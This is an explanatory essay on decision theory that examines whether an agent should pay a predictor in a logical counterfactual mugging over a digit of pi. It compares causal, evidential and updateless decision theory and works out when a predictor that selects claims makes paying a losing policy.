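# Should an agent pay a predictor that selects claims to exploit it?

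## What is a predictor that selects claims, and what does it ask for?

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose, and some of its most disputed cases involve a being that can foresee the agent's choices. In one of them, the being has computed the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. It tells you that the digit is 8, which is even, and asks you for $100. You will get nothing in return. It says it would have given you $10,000 if the digit had been odd, but only if you were someone who would pay the $100 when the digit is even. You did not know the digit beforehand, you have good reason to believe everything the being tells you, and you will never meet it again. Should you pay?

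The being is a predictor, which forecasts with some accuracy what you will do and acts on the forecast. Much of the literature, which consists largely of posts and comment threads on the forum LessWrong, calls it Omega. It can also forecast what you would do in situations that never come about, and in this scene it knows more mathematics than you do. Writers on these problems usually stipulate that it is honest, so that nobody can resolve the problem by suspecting a lie. But an honest predictor can tell you the truth about the digit and its rule for paying out without telling you why it is asking about this digit.

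The claim is the statement that the demand depends on, here "the 10,000th digit of pi is even". The selection procedure is the rule by which the predictor decides which claim to raise, which agent to approach and when. A predictor might pick a position in the expansion of pi at random and come to you with whatever digit is there. Or it might search for a position where you lose, skip the 10,001st digit because it is a 5, and come to you with the 10,000th. A selecting predictor is one whose procedure favours claims or occasions on which the agent loses.

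*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the puzzles facing agents that are part of the world they reason about. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a powerful predictor can steer an agent by choosing what to tell it, but that the agent chose its pattern of responses and can set that pattern to its own advantage. The dispute about paying is largely about which pattern benefits the agent.

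### Not knowing a digit of pi

The digit could not have been odd, so it may seem strange to ask what would have happened if it had been. You didn't know the digit because you hadn't computed it, and this kind of ignorance differs from ignorance about a coin toss.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty using the example of a computer whose program you know. You might be unsure of its output because the input depends on a coin toss you did not see, or because the program computes something you have not worked out, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even. Thinking alone can resolve only the second kind, which is called logical uncertainty. It concerns statements whose truth mathematics already fixes but which the agent has not worked out.

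Standard probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about a digit of pi. A true claim about pi follows from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2, and under the probability axioms an agent can't be less sure of a consequence than of its premise. A perfect Bayesian would have to be as sure of the 87,653rd digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. For agents with limited time to compute, Garrabrant and colleagues list a more modest requirement among the marks of good reasoning, which is that without better information, the probability given to a claim should match how often similar claims are true. That means about 10% for "this distant digit is a 7" and about one half for "this distant digit is even", which is why the being's offer looks like a bet on a coin toss.

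### Newcomb's problem and three decision theories

The classic problem involving a predictor is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes it, you may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one holding $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both.

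| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take two boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act with the best expected effects. Nothing it does now can change what is in the opaque box, so it takes both boxes, which is worth exactly $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box, whatever probability it gives to the million.

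Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that would be the best news about the world. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while taking both has 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000, so an EDT agent takes one.

Updateless decision theory (UDT) tells an agent to follow the policy that looks best by its starting probabilities, whatever it has since learned. The LessWrong wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory*, by abramdemski and JoshuaFox, defines a policy as a mapping from observations to actions, whereas CDT and EDT both pick a single action based on current beliefs. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor fills the opaque box for agents whose policy is to take one box, so UDT takes one box.

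Defenders of CDT accept that people who take one box end up richer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they reply that Newcomb's problem is an unusual case that rewards irrationality. Some also grant that a rational person who saw the problem coming would cultivate a disposition to take one box, but insist that the act itself is irrational. The debate continues in *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026), which considers, among other versions, a predictor that simulates your thoughts in such detail that you cannot tell whether you are the person or the simulation.

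EDT and UDT agree about Newcomb's problem for different reasons. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) helps to distinguish these reasons by sorting decision theories along two axes. The first is whether an agent connects its choice with outcomes by evidence, by causation or by a model that includes logical relations. The second is whether the agent takes its observations into account before it evaluates its options ("updateful") or evaluates a whole decision rule without doing so ("updateless"). Every combination is possible, and even updateless CDT takes one box in Newcomb's problem. You have no observation that separates the updateful and updateless approaches until the being tells you the digit.

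Judging single acts and judging policies can give different answers even when the predictor isn't superhuman. Demski and Garrabrant describe a game in which Alice receives a random card, high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob, who reasons well about Alice and does best by reporting his true belief, then states a probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Suppose her card is low. If she shows it, p falls to zero and she loses nothing. If she hides it and Bob expects her to hide every card, p stays at one half and she loses 25 cents. Showing is therefore better as a single act. But if her policy is to show low cards, Bob will infer that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a full dollar whenever she draws high. That policy costs her 50 cents a game on average, compared with 25 cents if she never shows a card.

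### Counterfactual mugging

Demski and Garrabrant treat Alice's game as equivalent to an older problem, counterfactual mugging. In Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), Omega tosses a fair coin. It asks you for $100 if the coin lands tails, and gives you $10,000 if the coin lands heads, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Omega explains all this and tells you that the coin came up tails.

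Nesov compares two points of view. Before the toss, an agent who refuses can expect $0, since no money changes hands on either side of the coin. An agent who pays can expect

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

After the toss, you choose between losing $100 and losing nothing. Nesov rules out the obvious other reasons to pay by stipulating that the deal is unique, that you won't see Omega again, and that your choice will change nothing else. He also asks the reader to assume that the coin is deterministic, so that hardly any branch of a many-worlds universe contains a version of you who collects the $10,000.

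Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* dates Nesov's post to 19 March 2009. Dai (2009) published the first statement of what became UDT on 13 August that year, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, with counterfactual mugging as his first example. He writes the whole situation as a short program that calls the agent's decision procedure, and he swaps Nesov's heads and tails. Even after learning that it lost the toss, the agent considers both outcomes of the coin. It works out what would happen in each if its procedure answered "give $100" to the news that it lost, and it chooses the answer with the best overall result.

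Dai notes that this depends on the predictor. Paying is worthwhile only if it makes a forecast of payment sufficiently more likely. With these sums, the increase only has to exceed one percentage point, because paying costs $50 on average and each point added to the chance of that forecast is worth 0.5 × 0.01 × $10,000 = $50.

CDT and EDT agents refuse to pay once they know the coin has gone against them. Both would have agreed to pay earlier, but abramdemski and JoshuaFox show that they stop being willing at different times. Suppose Omega predicts the agent's choice by scanning the agent and running the copy. A CDT agent will commit to paying before the scan, because the commitment then affects the copy. After the scan it refuses, even if the result of the toss is still unknown. An EDT agent, on the usual assumption that it regards its choice as correlated with the copy's, will commit at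 any time until it learns the result. However, if the agent thinks it might be the copy inside Omega's simulation, both CDT and EDT can lead it to pay.

The pi example is a logical counterfactual mugging, the same offer with a mathematical fact in place of the coin. If you give "even" a probability of one half before you hear the answer, the expected value of a policy of paying is again $4,950. The predictor's task also makes sense, since it only has to work out what you would do if told that the digit is even. But while the coin's result was undetermined before Omega tossed it, the digit was always fixed, and you just didn't know it. Much of the debate is about whether that ignorance is a good enough basis for judging a policy as if the digit could have been either even or odd.

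### Two senses of paying in advance

That an agent should pay "in advance" can mean either of two things, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

Paying can mean handing over a stake before the answer is known. You give the predictor $100 now, and it gives you $10,000 if the digit proves odd. This is an ordinary bet, and its expected value is 0.5 × $10,000 − $100 = $4,900 if one half is the right probability. Garrabrant and colleagues use bets of this kind to explain what a degree of belief in a mathematical claim means. A reasoner who gives the claim 50% will buy or sell, for 50 cents, a share worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing otherwise. The predictor doesn't need to forecast anything about you, because you have already paid. CDT, EDT and UDT all accept such a bet when the odds are good.

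It can also mean committing beforehand to pay $100 on demand if the being comes and tells you that the digit is even. This arrangement is worth $4,950, which is $50 more than the stake, because you pay only half the time. The awkward feature is that you pay after learning that you will get no money back.

Nesov describes how an agent that knew of the game in advance could commit to paying. It signs a contract with a third party under which it forfeits $1,000 if it refuses Omega. If the coin then lands tails, paying costs $100 and refusing costs $1,000, so every theory recommends paying. In his problem, though, the agent learns of the game only after the toss, when it is too late to sign a contract. UDT recommends acting as if it had made every commitment it would have wanted to make. CDT and EDT recommend keeping the $100, even if their followers wish they had been able to commit beforehand.

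Philosophers call tying one's hands in this way binding, and they disagree about whether an agent's inability to do it excuses a decision theory. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne defend standard decision theory by arguing that a decision rule is not at fault if it leads to disaster only for agents who cannot bind themselves. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2009) argues that this principle has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory, and suggests rejecting it. Anyone who accepts the principle can blame the missing $4,950 on the lack of a contract rather than on CDT, but those who reject it will want a theory that recommends paying even without a contract.

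The being in the opening scene demands money, and the case for paying it depends on a probability of one half. In Nesov's version, that probability comes from a fair coin, and nobody knows how it will land before Omega tosses it. In the version with pi, the probability comes from your not having computed the digit. The being had already computed it before speaking to you, so it may have chosen this digit because it is even.

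## Why pay at all if the claim was picked without regard to its truth?

Suppose the being drew the number 10,000 from a hat and would have come to you whatever the 10,000th digit of pi was. Nesov makes a similar assumption in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), a follow-up post that replaces the coin with a digit of pi. A commenter objected that Omega could have known the digit beforehand and so could reliably extract money from people who pay. Nesov replied that Omega isn't trying to win, and that its decision to run the game doesn't depend on the digit.

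On this assumption, one reason to pay is that a policy of paying makes money on average. As far as anyone can tell, about half the digits of pi are even. If the being made its offer at a thousand positions drawn from the hat, an agent with this policy would lose $100 at about 500 of them and receive $10,000 at the others, for an average gain of $4,950, the same as with the coin. All of this money would change hands in the real world, so nobody would have to imagine a digit being other than it is. Nesov suggests treating the position as a random variable, so that the choice of position plays the part of the coin toss.

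But you receive only one offer, and you know both the position and the digit when you decide. Nesov's main argument is about what the predictor does at a single position.

### Replacing the digit in the agent's code

The agent in this argument is a computer program containing a procedure, Pi(n), that computes the n-th digit of pi. Nesov takes the 10,001st digit, which is 5. Since 5 is odd, the predictor owes $10,000 to any agent that would have paid if the digit had been even.

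An agent might hope to collect that reward without ever having to pay. It could run this line:

`if(Is_Odd(Pi(n))) then Give("$100");`

At position 10,000 the digit is even, so the program doesn't hand over the agent's $100. At position 10,001, a predictor that ran the program would see it compute a 5 and offer the $100, and might conclude that this agent pays. The agent would win at odd digits and lose nothing at even ones.

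Nesov's Omega doesn't run the program as it stands. It wants to know what the agent would do if the 10,001st digit were even, so it finds the expression Is_Odd(Pi(n)), which normally comes out true, and writes "false" in its place. It leaves the rest of the code alone and runs the result:

`if(false) then Give("$100");`

This program never pays, and the agent gets no reward. An agent whose code pays when the digit is even would pass the same test. If the digit is equally likely to be even or odd, the policies compare as follows.

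| The agent's rule | Digit is even | Digit is odd | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if the digit is even | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Pay only if the digit is odd, and the predictor replaces the digit | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Pay only if the digit is odd, and the predictor runs the code unchanged | $0 | $10,000 | $5,000 |

Nesov points out that we already accept the same operation for a coin. Let heads be the side that earns the reward, and consider an agent that pays only if the coin lands heads. When it lands heads, Omega has to work out what the agent would have done on tails, so it replaces "heads" with "tails" in the agent's information, runs the code and finds that the agent refuses. Nobody objects to this on the grounds that the coin really landed heads. Nesov concludes that we should give up the intuition that a coin could turn out either way but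 a mathematical claim could not, at least where "could" refers to the alternatives an agent considers when deciding.

The one difference he grants is that the state of the coin enters the agent's program as a single explicit value, which is easy to find and change, whereas the program computes the parity of a digit, perhaps in code so obscure that no single expression corresponds to it. He answers that we can tell from the problem itself what to look for. When you ask what you would do if the digit were even, you are referring to whatever in you works out the digit.

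If this is right, there is a coherent test that agents with a policy of paying would pass. It doesn't yet follow that an agent should still care about the test once it knows the digit is even.

### Writing the program that will face the demand

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) offers a reason to care by separating the agent that chooses the policy from the program that carries it out. An AI has to write a program that will face the demand, this time about the millionth digit of pi. The AI lacks the resources to compute the digit, but the program will have enough computing power to know it when the demand comes. The AI receives any money the program wins and bears any loss.

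The AI only has to decide whether the program should pay if asked. Deciding yes means accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. Any AI that considers an unknown digit about equally likely to be odd or even will take that bet, so it will write a program that pays despite having a proof that the digit is even.

Suppose instead that there is no second program, and the AI itself computes the digit and faces the demand. If it would refuse at that point, it has a reason beforehand to replace itself with something that would pay. An agent is reflectively consistent if it has no such reason to change how it decides. So a reflectively consistent agent that bets on digits of pi must keep weighing the odd and even cases by its original probabilities, even after it has proved which one is real. The post calls these weights a "logical prior". It describes the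 conclusion as startling, because the demand looks to the program like a request to pay because 2 + 2 = 4, and it ends with the question of whether there is a way out.

The argument needs an agent that can't yet compute the digit, and *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), from a meeting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, likewise recommends that a "stupid" agent of this kind pay. A more basic limitation emerges from a comment on the 2012 post, which distinguishes the question of what kind of AI to write from the question of what decision theory to follow. The successor argument is a strong answer to the first, but it answers the second only for people who already think that an agent should do whatever it would have programmed a successor to do. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne don't blame a decision rule for an agent's inability to bind itself, so they could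 accept every step about the program and still keep the $100.

### Do updateless agents keep their own design?

An agent that refuses to pay has a motive to rewrite itself. Defenders of UDT have long assumed that an updateless agent has no such motive. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) knew of no published proof of this and set out to supply one in *Understanding Trust*. They call a set of properties "tiling" if an agent that has them isn't motivated to change them over time. They offer what they call mathematical sketches.

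Their easiest result concerns UDT 1.1, the version in which the agent selects its whole policy in a single step. They assume that the world is fair, meaning that how well a policy does depends only on the agent's behaviour, not on how it thinks or what language its code is in. For every policy that involves rewriting oneself, another policy produces the same behaviour without rewriting. Because the world is fair, the two policies have the same expected value, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

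Demski and colleagues don't find this very satisfying. An agent that fixes its whole policy at once never has to trust a later version of itself, and no realistic agent could plan for every situation in one computation. They turn to the original version, UDT 1.0, which chooses an action for one observation at a time but still judges it by the agent's starting probabilities. This version can fail to coordinate with itself. For example, it might have to press a red or green button twice, with its memory wiped in between, earning $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other self to press red, it presses red.

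To prove that UDT 1.0 does not modify itself, Demski and colleagues first assume that no such traps exist, which they concede comes close to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good. In a further theorem, the agent instead reasons about its own decision procedure, but the theorem still needs an assumption about coordination, and it restricts each self-modification to changing the response to one observation. It also requires the agent to estimate the value of its later choice as accurately as if it knew what the choice would be. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is.

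None of these theorems covers a claim about a digit of pi. They apply to an agent with well-defined starting probabilities and a definite list of things it might observe. An agent that is unsure about mathematics has neither, since its earliest opinions about unproved claims may be almost arbitrary, and it changes its mind by thinking as well as by observing. Demski and colleagues report that earlier joint work with Martín Soto produced a version of UDT for such agents, but that the version was not very good and the work yielded no theorem of this kind. They conjecture that better conditions on the agent's beliefs will yield such a theorem. So the claim that a reflectively consistent agent pays in the logical case rests on the successor argument and has no general proof.

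They also use a variant of counterfactual mugging to show what they would want from such a theory. Omega asks you for $10 if a coin lands heads, and gives you $100 if it lands tails and Omega predicts you would have paid on heads. The coin is biased, every bias is equally likely, and you see some practice tosses first. In one version, Omega considers only what you would do after seeing those particular tosses. You should use them to estimate the chance of heads and pay if it is below 10/11, where the expected loss ($10 × 10/11) equals the expected gain ($100 × 1/11). In the other version, the chance that Omega rewards you is your overall probability of paying, averaged over all the practice tosses you might have seen. You should then pay even after a long run of heads, because being willing to do so also raises your chance of a reward in cases where that run never happened. UDT 1.1 takes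 the practice tosses into account exactly when Omega's prediction does.

### What the predictor computes when the digit is odd

It is harder to say what Omega is forecasting with a digit of pi than with a coin, where you can just stipulate which of these forecasts it makes. In one of the first comments on *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, a commenter asked Nesov whether he would still pay if the claim were about the 10,000th positive integer, or about 0, and if so, how Omega could work out what happens when 0 is odd.

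The commenter also argued that an agent's code doesn't objectively determine what it would do if 1 were even, or if the 10,001st digit of pi were even, so Omega's answer depends on how someone wrote Omega. An agent that knew Omega's code, and wanted the reward badly enough, would change its own code so that Omega's calculation favoured it. The commenter concluded that if problems like this count, no decision procedure is reflectively consistent, because any of them could meet a predictor that gives it a reason to change.

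Nesov thought facts differ by degree in how hard they are to replace. A fact that reaches the agent through a single observation is the easiest. The 10,000th digit of pi is one step harder, but hardly anything else the agent knows depends on it. Nearly everything the agent knows depends on the fact that 1 is odd, so replacing that fact would require drastic changes, with no obvious right way to make them. He also denied that replacing a fact creates a contradiction. Omega removes the correct procedure for computing pi and writes in a 7, rather than forcing that procedure to produce a 7. The result is an ordinary program that differs from the original.

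This is convincing for a program with a line that calls Pi(n), but less so for a mind that stores its mathematics in no particular place. A predictor could try to edit the agent's belief about the digit together with everything the agent infers from it, but a false claim about pi, added to the rest of arithmetic, implies every statement, so the edit has no clear stopping point. A limited agent might not reason long enough to reach a contradiction, and then the edit could be harmless. Still, there may be no single correct way to divide up an arbitrary mind to make the edit, and different ways may give different forecasts. In that case, an agent might earn more by fooling a particular predictor's method than by being willing to pay.

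The commenter on Nesov's post also suggested avoiding the difficulty by asking what you would do if you were *told* that the digit is even. That question has an objective answer, since the predictor can run your code with those words as input. It has to tell the simulated copy something false, though it never lies to you. If you would take the predictor's word for the digit, the forecast is as well defined as it is with a coin, and the case for paying is just as strong.

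The difficulty returns if you would check the digit yourself. A commenter on the 2012 post, jacobt, considers an agent that verifies the digit before Omega asks for money. When the digit is odd, a copy that runs the check will find that it is odd, so there seems to be no answer to what you would have done after verifying that it was even. Imagining that the check malfunctioned would mean, as jacobt says, doubting your own mental faculties.

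Another participant in that discussion proposed that Omega should look for proofs of two statements, "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses", and go by the shorter proof. If the digit is odd, both statements are provable, since anything follows from a false assumption. But if the agent's code plainly makes it pay on an even digit, the first statement has a short proof, while a proof of the second may be much longer because it may have to establish first that the digit is odd.

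The rule breaks down when the parity of the digit has a very short proof, and someone replied by asking why an agent should lose its reward because of that. A possible answer from the same discussion is that a mathematical fact can stand in for a coin only if it is harder to settle than simple facts about the agent. For example, nobody would have agreed in advance to pay if 1 = 1. On this view, the duty to pay weakens as the claim gets easier to settle, which is a more modest position than Nesov's.

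Counterpossibles are conditionals that start from something logically impossible. Soares and Fallenstein argue in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* that decision theory for generally intelligent agents embedded in their environments needs an account of them. One of their attempts uses graphical models, and the other searches for proofs, much as the rule for Omega does.

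### Paying for a world that could never exist

Suppose the predictor's method is clear and you would pass its test. You have still learned that the digit is 8, and it was never going to be anything else. Why give up $100 for a reward that nobody will ever receive?

Schwarz makes a similar complaint about blackmail in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Under functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT, a victim who could avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 should refuse, because people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz finds this insane, since the victim is already being blackmailed and escaping it "isn't on the table". His complaint seems to apply even more strongly to pi, because the digit could not have been odd, whereas the victim might not have been blackmailed.

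A comment on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* makes this an objection from within UDT. A UDT agent starts with a fixed collection of possible worlds, and observations only tell it where in the collection it is. After a coin toss, the world where the coin landed the other way is still in the collection, and the agent can still value what happens there. A proof about pi changes the agent's view of the collection itself. This gives the agent reason to re-evaluate its whole policy, although it could have foreseen at the start how each possible proof would change its evaluation. The commenter doesn't know how to balance these points of view, but says the answer to this puzzle seems to be not to pay.

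Dai suggested a reply that doesn't require anyone to care about impossible worlds, in which mathematical truths are different. If Omega makes its forecast by altering the agent's code and running it, then an agent whose calculation gives an even digit can't tell why. The digit may be even, or it may be odd and the agent may be the altered copy, in which case paying earns $10,000 for the original in the real world. If the two cases are equally likely, the agent should act as if it didn't know the digit, and pay. However, the reply works only if the predictor runs something that the agent could be. If the predictor instead makes its forecast by a short proof about the agent's code, the agent has no reason to suspect that it is a copy.

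A symmetrical version of the offer also poses a problem for the objection. Suppose the being asks for $100 whatever the digit is, and gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would also have paid had the parity been different. Agents that would pay in both cases end up $9,900 richer, whatever the digit, while agents that would refuse in both cases get nothing. Someone who cares only about real money therefore has a reason to want a policy of paying, even after learning the digit. Yet once you know that the digit is even, paying can only affect what you would have received had it been odd, so the objection implies that you should refuse here as well. The reason to want a policy of paying is missing in the original offer, because an agent that meets an even digit gains nothing by having been a payer, so a critic can accept paying in the symmetrical case without accepting it in the original.

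One can also concede that paying is irrational and still recommend it, as *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* does, out of loyalty to your past self. You make one general commitment now to do whatever it would have been good to commit to, and it covers offers you never foresaw. The post presents this as an advantage over theories that assess plans or dispositions using everything the agent currently knows. Those theories fail if the coin is deterministic, because the other outcome was never possible and drops out of the calculation. A digit of pi is fully deterministic, so the same problem arises there. But the argument gives no reason to pay today to someone who has never made the general commitment.

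### Are such demands too rare to matter?

In practice, an agent could ignore what it has observed when it chooses a policy, but take full account of anything it has computed. It would pay after an unlucky coin toss and refuse after computing an unlucky digit of pi. A commenter proposed this in 2024 in response to *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), in which Soto doubts that updateless reasoning would greatly improve bargaining between very capable agents. An agent that follows the proposal never has a motive to avoid thinking clearly, and it can still cooperate in the Newcomb-like problems that are likely to arise. It does badly if many predictors make demands about digits of pi, but the commenter saw no reason to expect that. If such demands became common, the agent could arrange to pay by some other means, such as building a second agent that would.

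Soto agreed that the demand in its original form won't be common, but replied that bargaining can have the same structure. Suppose you study a rival's program and work out that it will insist on 90% of whatever you are dividing. If you act on this result, you accept 10%. If your policy was to reject such terms whatever you computed about the rival, a rival able to foresee that might never have insisted on them. But rejecting the offer means giving up a sure 10% for the sake of a case that your calculation has ruled out. This gives agents an incentive to commit themselves before they work out what the others will do, a situation people in this field call a commitment race.

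He was equally doubtful about building a second agent. You would have to decide to build it before you had thought much about anything, so you might well commit to something foolish. He also questioned, citing the philosopher W. V. Quine, whether there is a sharp line between what an agent computes and what it observes, but he said this might make no difference in practice.

The commenter asked for a bargaining example in which it helps to disregard what you have computed, because the examples in Soto's post, where agents rush into terrible commitments, seemed to show the opposite. Soto didn't supply one in the thread. He had warned that doing what looks best by one's starting probabilities can have dangerous consequences, so his reply isn't a general endorsement of paying. The commenter was willing to lose some money to the occasional honest predictor in exchange for an agent that can always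 think safely.

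## What changes when the predictor knows the answer before it picks the claim?

So far, the case for paying has relied on Nesov's stipulation that Omega's decision to run the game doesn't depend on the digit. The agent can't observe how Omega makes that decision. Without the stipulation, a predictor that already knows the digit has "a strategy for reliably extracting money from you", as the commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* objected.

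If the choice of position in pi serves as the coin toss, a predictor that looks at the digits first chooses the outcome. For example, it could start at a random position and move along until it reaches an even digit, which takes two digits on average because about half are even. If it demanded payment at a thousand such positions, an agent with a policy of paying would lose $100,000 and get nothing back. The same policy would have earned the agent about $4,950,000 if the thousand positions had been chosen at random.

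The other arguments for paying fail too. If an AI knew that the predictor only raises even digits and had to write a program to face the demand, it would write one that refuses, so reflective consistency now favours refusing. Dai's suggestion that the agent might be an altered copy doesn't help either. A predictor that never raises an odd digit has no reward to decide on, so paying as a copy would earn the original nothing.

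Selection makes no difference to the symmetrical offer, in which the being asks for $100 whatever the digit is. Agents that always pay come out ahead whether the digit is even or odd, so a predictor can't hurt them by choosing one or the other.

Commenters on the original *Counterfactual Mugging* had the same dispute about a coin. One argued that Omega can know the result in advance, and can even demand $100 over a coin it will toss in a thousand years, as long as the agent's own odds start at 50/50. Another replied that this works only if Omega's decision to make the bet didn't depend on what it knew about the coin. Someone else thought it wouldn't matter even if Omega had chosen every result itself, as long as we have no reason to shift the probability in either direction.

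The last of these is correct, but its proviso is hard to meet. If the predictor is equally likely to be a miser who raises only even digits or a philanthropist who raises only odd ones, your chance of losing is still one half, and a policy of paying is still worth $4,950. But you may well have reason to think misers are more common. A participant in the same thread asked why Omega, if it wants more money rather than less, would ever toss a coin that would come up heads. The fair game costs Omega an average of $4,950 per payer, so nobody would run it for profit. But another commenter pointed out that the Omega of these puzzles leaves boxes with millions of dollars lying around, so it doesn't seem to mind giving money away.

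### How much selection is too much?

The condition derived here, and the figures that follow from it, are this reference's own arithmetic and don't come from Nesov or the commenters.

Let c be the cost of paying and r the reward. Selection reliability, k, is the probability that the claim the predictor picks goes against the agent. Prediction accuracy, q, is the probability that the predictor correctly predicts whether the agent would pay. Assume for now that the predictor is equally accurate about payers and refusers, and that it ignores the agent's policy when it picks the claim.

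An agent with a policy of paying loses c with probability k. With probability 1 − k the claim goes its way, and it then receives r if the predictor correctly forecasts that it would have paid:

value of paying = (1 − k)qr − kc.

An agent that refuses never hands over anything, and it sometimes collects the reward because the predictor has mistaken it for a payer:

value of refusing = (1 − k)(1 − q)r.

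Paying is the better policy when the first value exceeds the second, that is, when (1 − k)(2q − 1)r > kc. Solving for k gives

k < (2q − 1)r / ((2q − 1)r + c).

With a cost of $100, a reward of $10,000 and a predictor that never errs, the limit is 10,000/10,100, or 99.0%. The limit falls to 2,000/2,100, or 95.2%, if the predictor is right 60% of the time, and to 50% if it is right 50.5% of the time. This agrees with the earlier result that, on a fair coin, paying has to raise the chance of a favourable forecast by more than one percentage point. If k is 1, you should never pay, however accurate the predictor or large the reward, because you never receive the reward.

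The limits are high because the reward is a hundred times the cost. One commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* swapped the amounts, so that Omega would have given you $100 if you had been willing to hand over $10,000. With a perfect predictor, the limit is then 100/10,100, or about 1%, and paying is a terrible policy if the coin is fair. But as someone replied, you would still want to be willing to pay if Omega had a one-in-a-billion chance of asking for the $10,000 and otherwise gave $100 to anyone who would have paid.

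In another variant, Omega says that a quirk in your neurology would have made you agree beforehand to stake $100 against $46.32, and that you lost. That bet is worth taking only if your chance of losing is below 46.32/146.32, or 31.7%, so you shouldn't pay even if the coin was fair. The person who replied in the thread also refused, arguing that what counts is the right answer rather than what a faulty brain would have produced. So a policy of paying doesn't oblige you to honour every bet you might have agreed to.

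A predictor that selects claims can reach a selection reliability of 99%, or even 100%, because even digits are so easy to find. The more natural question is therefore how likely the predictor is to be selecting. If this probability is s and the predictor is otherwise fair, then k = s + (1 − s)/2. With perfect forecasts, k is below 99.0% whenever s is below 98.0%. Paying beats refusing by the following amounts.

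| Chance that the predictor selects (s) | Selection reliability (k) | Advantage of paying, accuracy 100% | Advantage of paying, accuracy 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | $4,950 | $950 |
| 50% | 75% | $2,425 | $425 |
| 90% | 95% | $405 | $5 |
| 98% | 99% | $1 | −$79 |
| 100% | 100% | −$100 | −$100 |

So on these stakes, paying is the better policy even if you are 90% sure that the predictor is trying to take your money. This result is uncomfortable, and a larger reward makes it worse. If the predictor promises $1,000,000 instead of $10,000, the limit on s rises from 98.0% to 99.98%. But a perfectly selecting predictor can promise any sum because it never has to pay, while a fair one has to be able to afford what it promises. An agent should therefore raise its estimate of s as the promised reward r grows.

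### Why a sincere promise can be worthless

A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* retold the problem with lottery tickets. A company has printed 100 tickets at $100 each, one of which wins $10,000. Ninety-eight have already lost when the company's van comes to your house. You aren't home, so your friend Bob buys one of the last two tickets for you. It loses, and Bob asks you for $100. Two people replied that you owe him the money. One reasoned that the ticket was worth $5,000 when Bob bought it.

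Now suppose that Bob bought both tickets, scratched them, kept the winner and brought you the loser. He may say sincerely that he would have let you have the $10,000 if the ticket he brought you had won, and he may be someone who keeps his word. But he would never have brought you a winning ticket, so you owe him nothing.

The selecting predictor's promise has the same defect. "Had this digit been odd, I would have paid you" can mean that the predictor would have paid if it had raised this digit and the digit had been odd, which it can sincerely promise. The sentence can also mean that you would now have $10,000 if the digit had been odd. That is false for a selecting predictor, which would have moved on to another position and found an even digit there. In Nesov's version both readings are true, since Omega would have come to you about the same digit anyway, and it is easy to hear the first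 reading and assume the second.

If you can question an honest predictor, the useful question is how it chose the position. The answer depends on what the predictor actually did, so you avoid the puzzles about what would have happened if pi had been different. An answer such as "I drew it from a hat, and I would have come to you whatever I found" is worth more than any increase in the reward.

Stipulating that the predictor is honest doesn't settle whether to pay it. Another commenter, posing as Omega, asked everyone in the thread for $100 over a coin that had supposedly come up tails, and one reader answered, "I don't believe you." The stipulation rules out a liar who would never have paid, but an honest predictor that makes sure it never has to pay is just as bad for anyone who gives it money.

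### How an updateless agent protects itself

An updateless agent might seem especially easy to exploit because, when it weighs its policy, it disregards the news that the digit is even. How can it infer that someone has picked an even digit on purpose?

The agent doesn't need the hint, because its starting probabilities cover the predictor's behaviour as well as the digits of pi. This is easy to see in Dai's formulation of UDT, where the agent knows the situation as a program that calls the agent's decision procedure. In the program for the fair game, the predictor draws a position and looks at the digit. If the digit is even, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it is odd, the predictor forecasts the agent's answer and may pay out $10,000. In the program for the selecting predictor, the predictor draws a position, moves along until it finds an even digit, and asks for $100. The agent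 can work out that answering "give $100" in this second program costs it $100 on every run and never leads to a payout. So it refuses, and it could have decided to refuse before anyone mentioned a digit.

The agent would get into trouble by confusing two probabilities. It may give "the 10,000th digit is even" a probability of one half, but the probability that the digit it will be asked about is even can be anything from 0 to 1, depending on the predictor. Only the second probability belongs in the calculation. An agent that uses the first will pay a selecting predictor every time, but that is because it models the predictor wrongly, and UDT doesn't require the agent to model the predictor that way.

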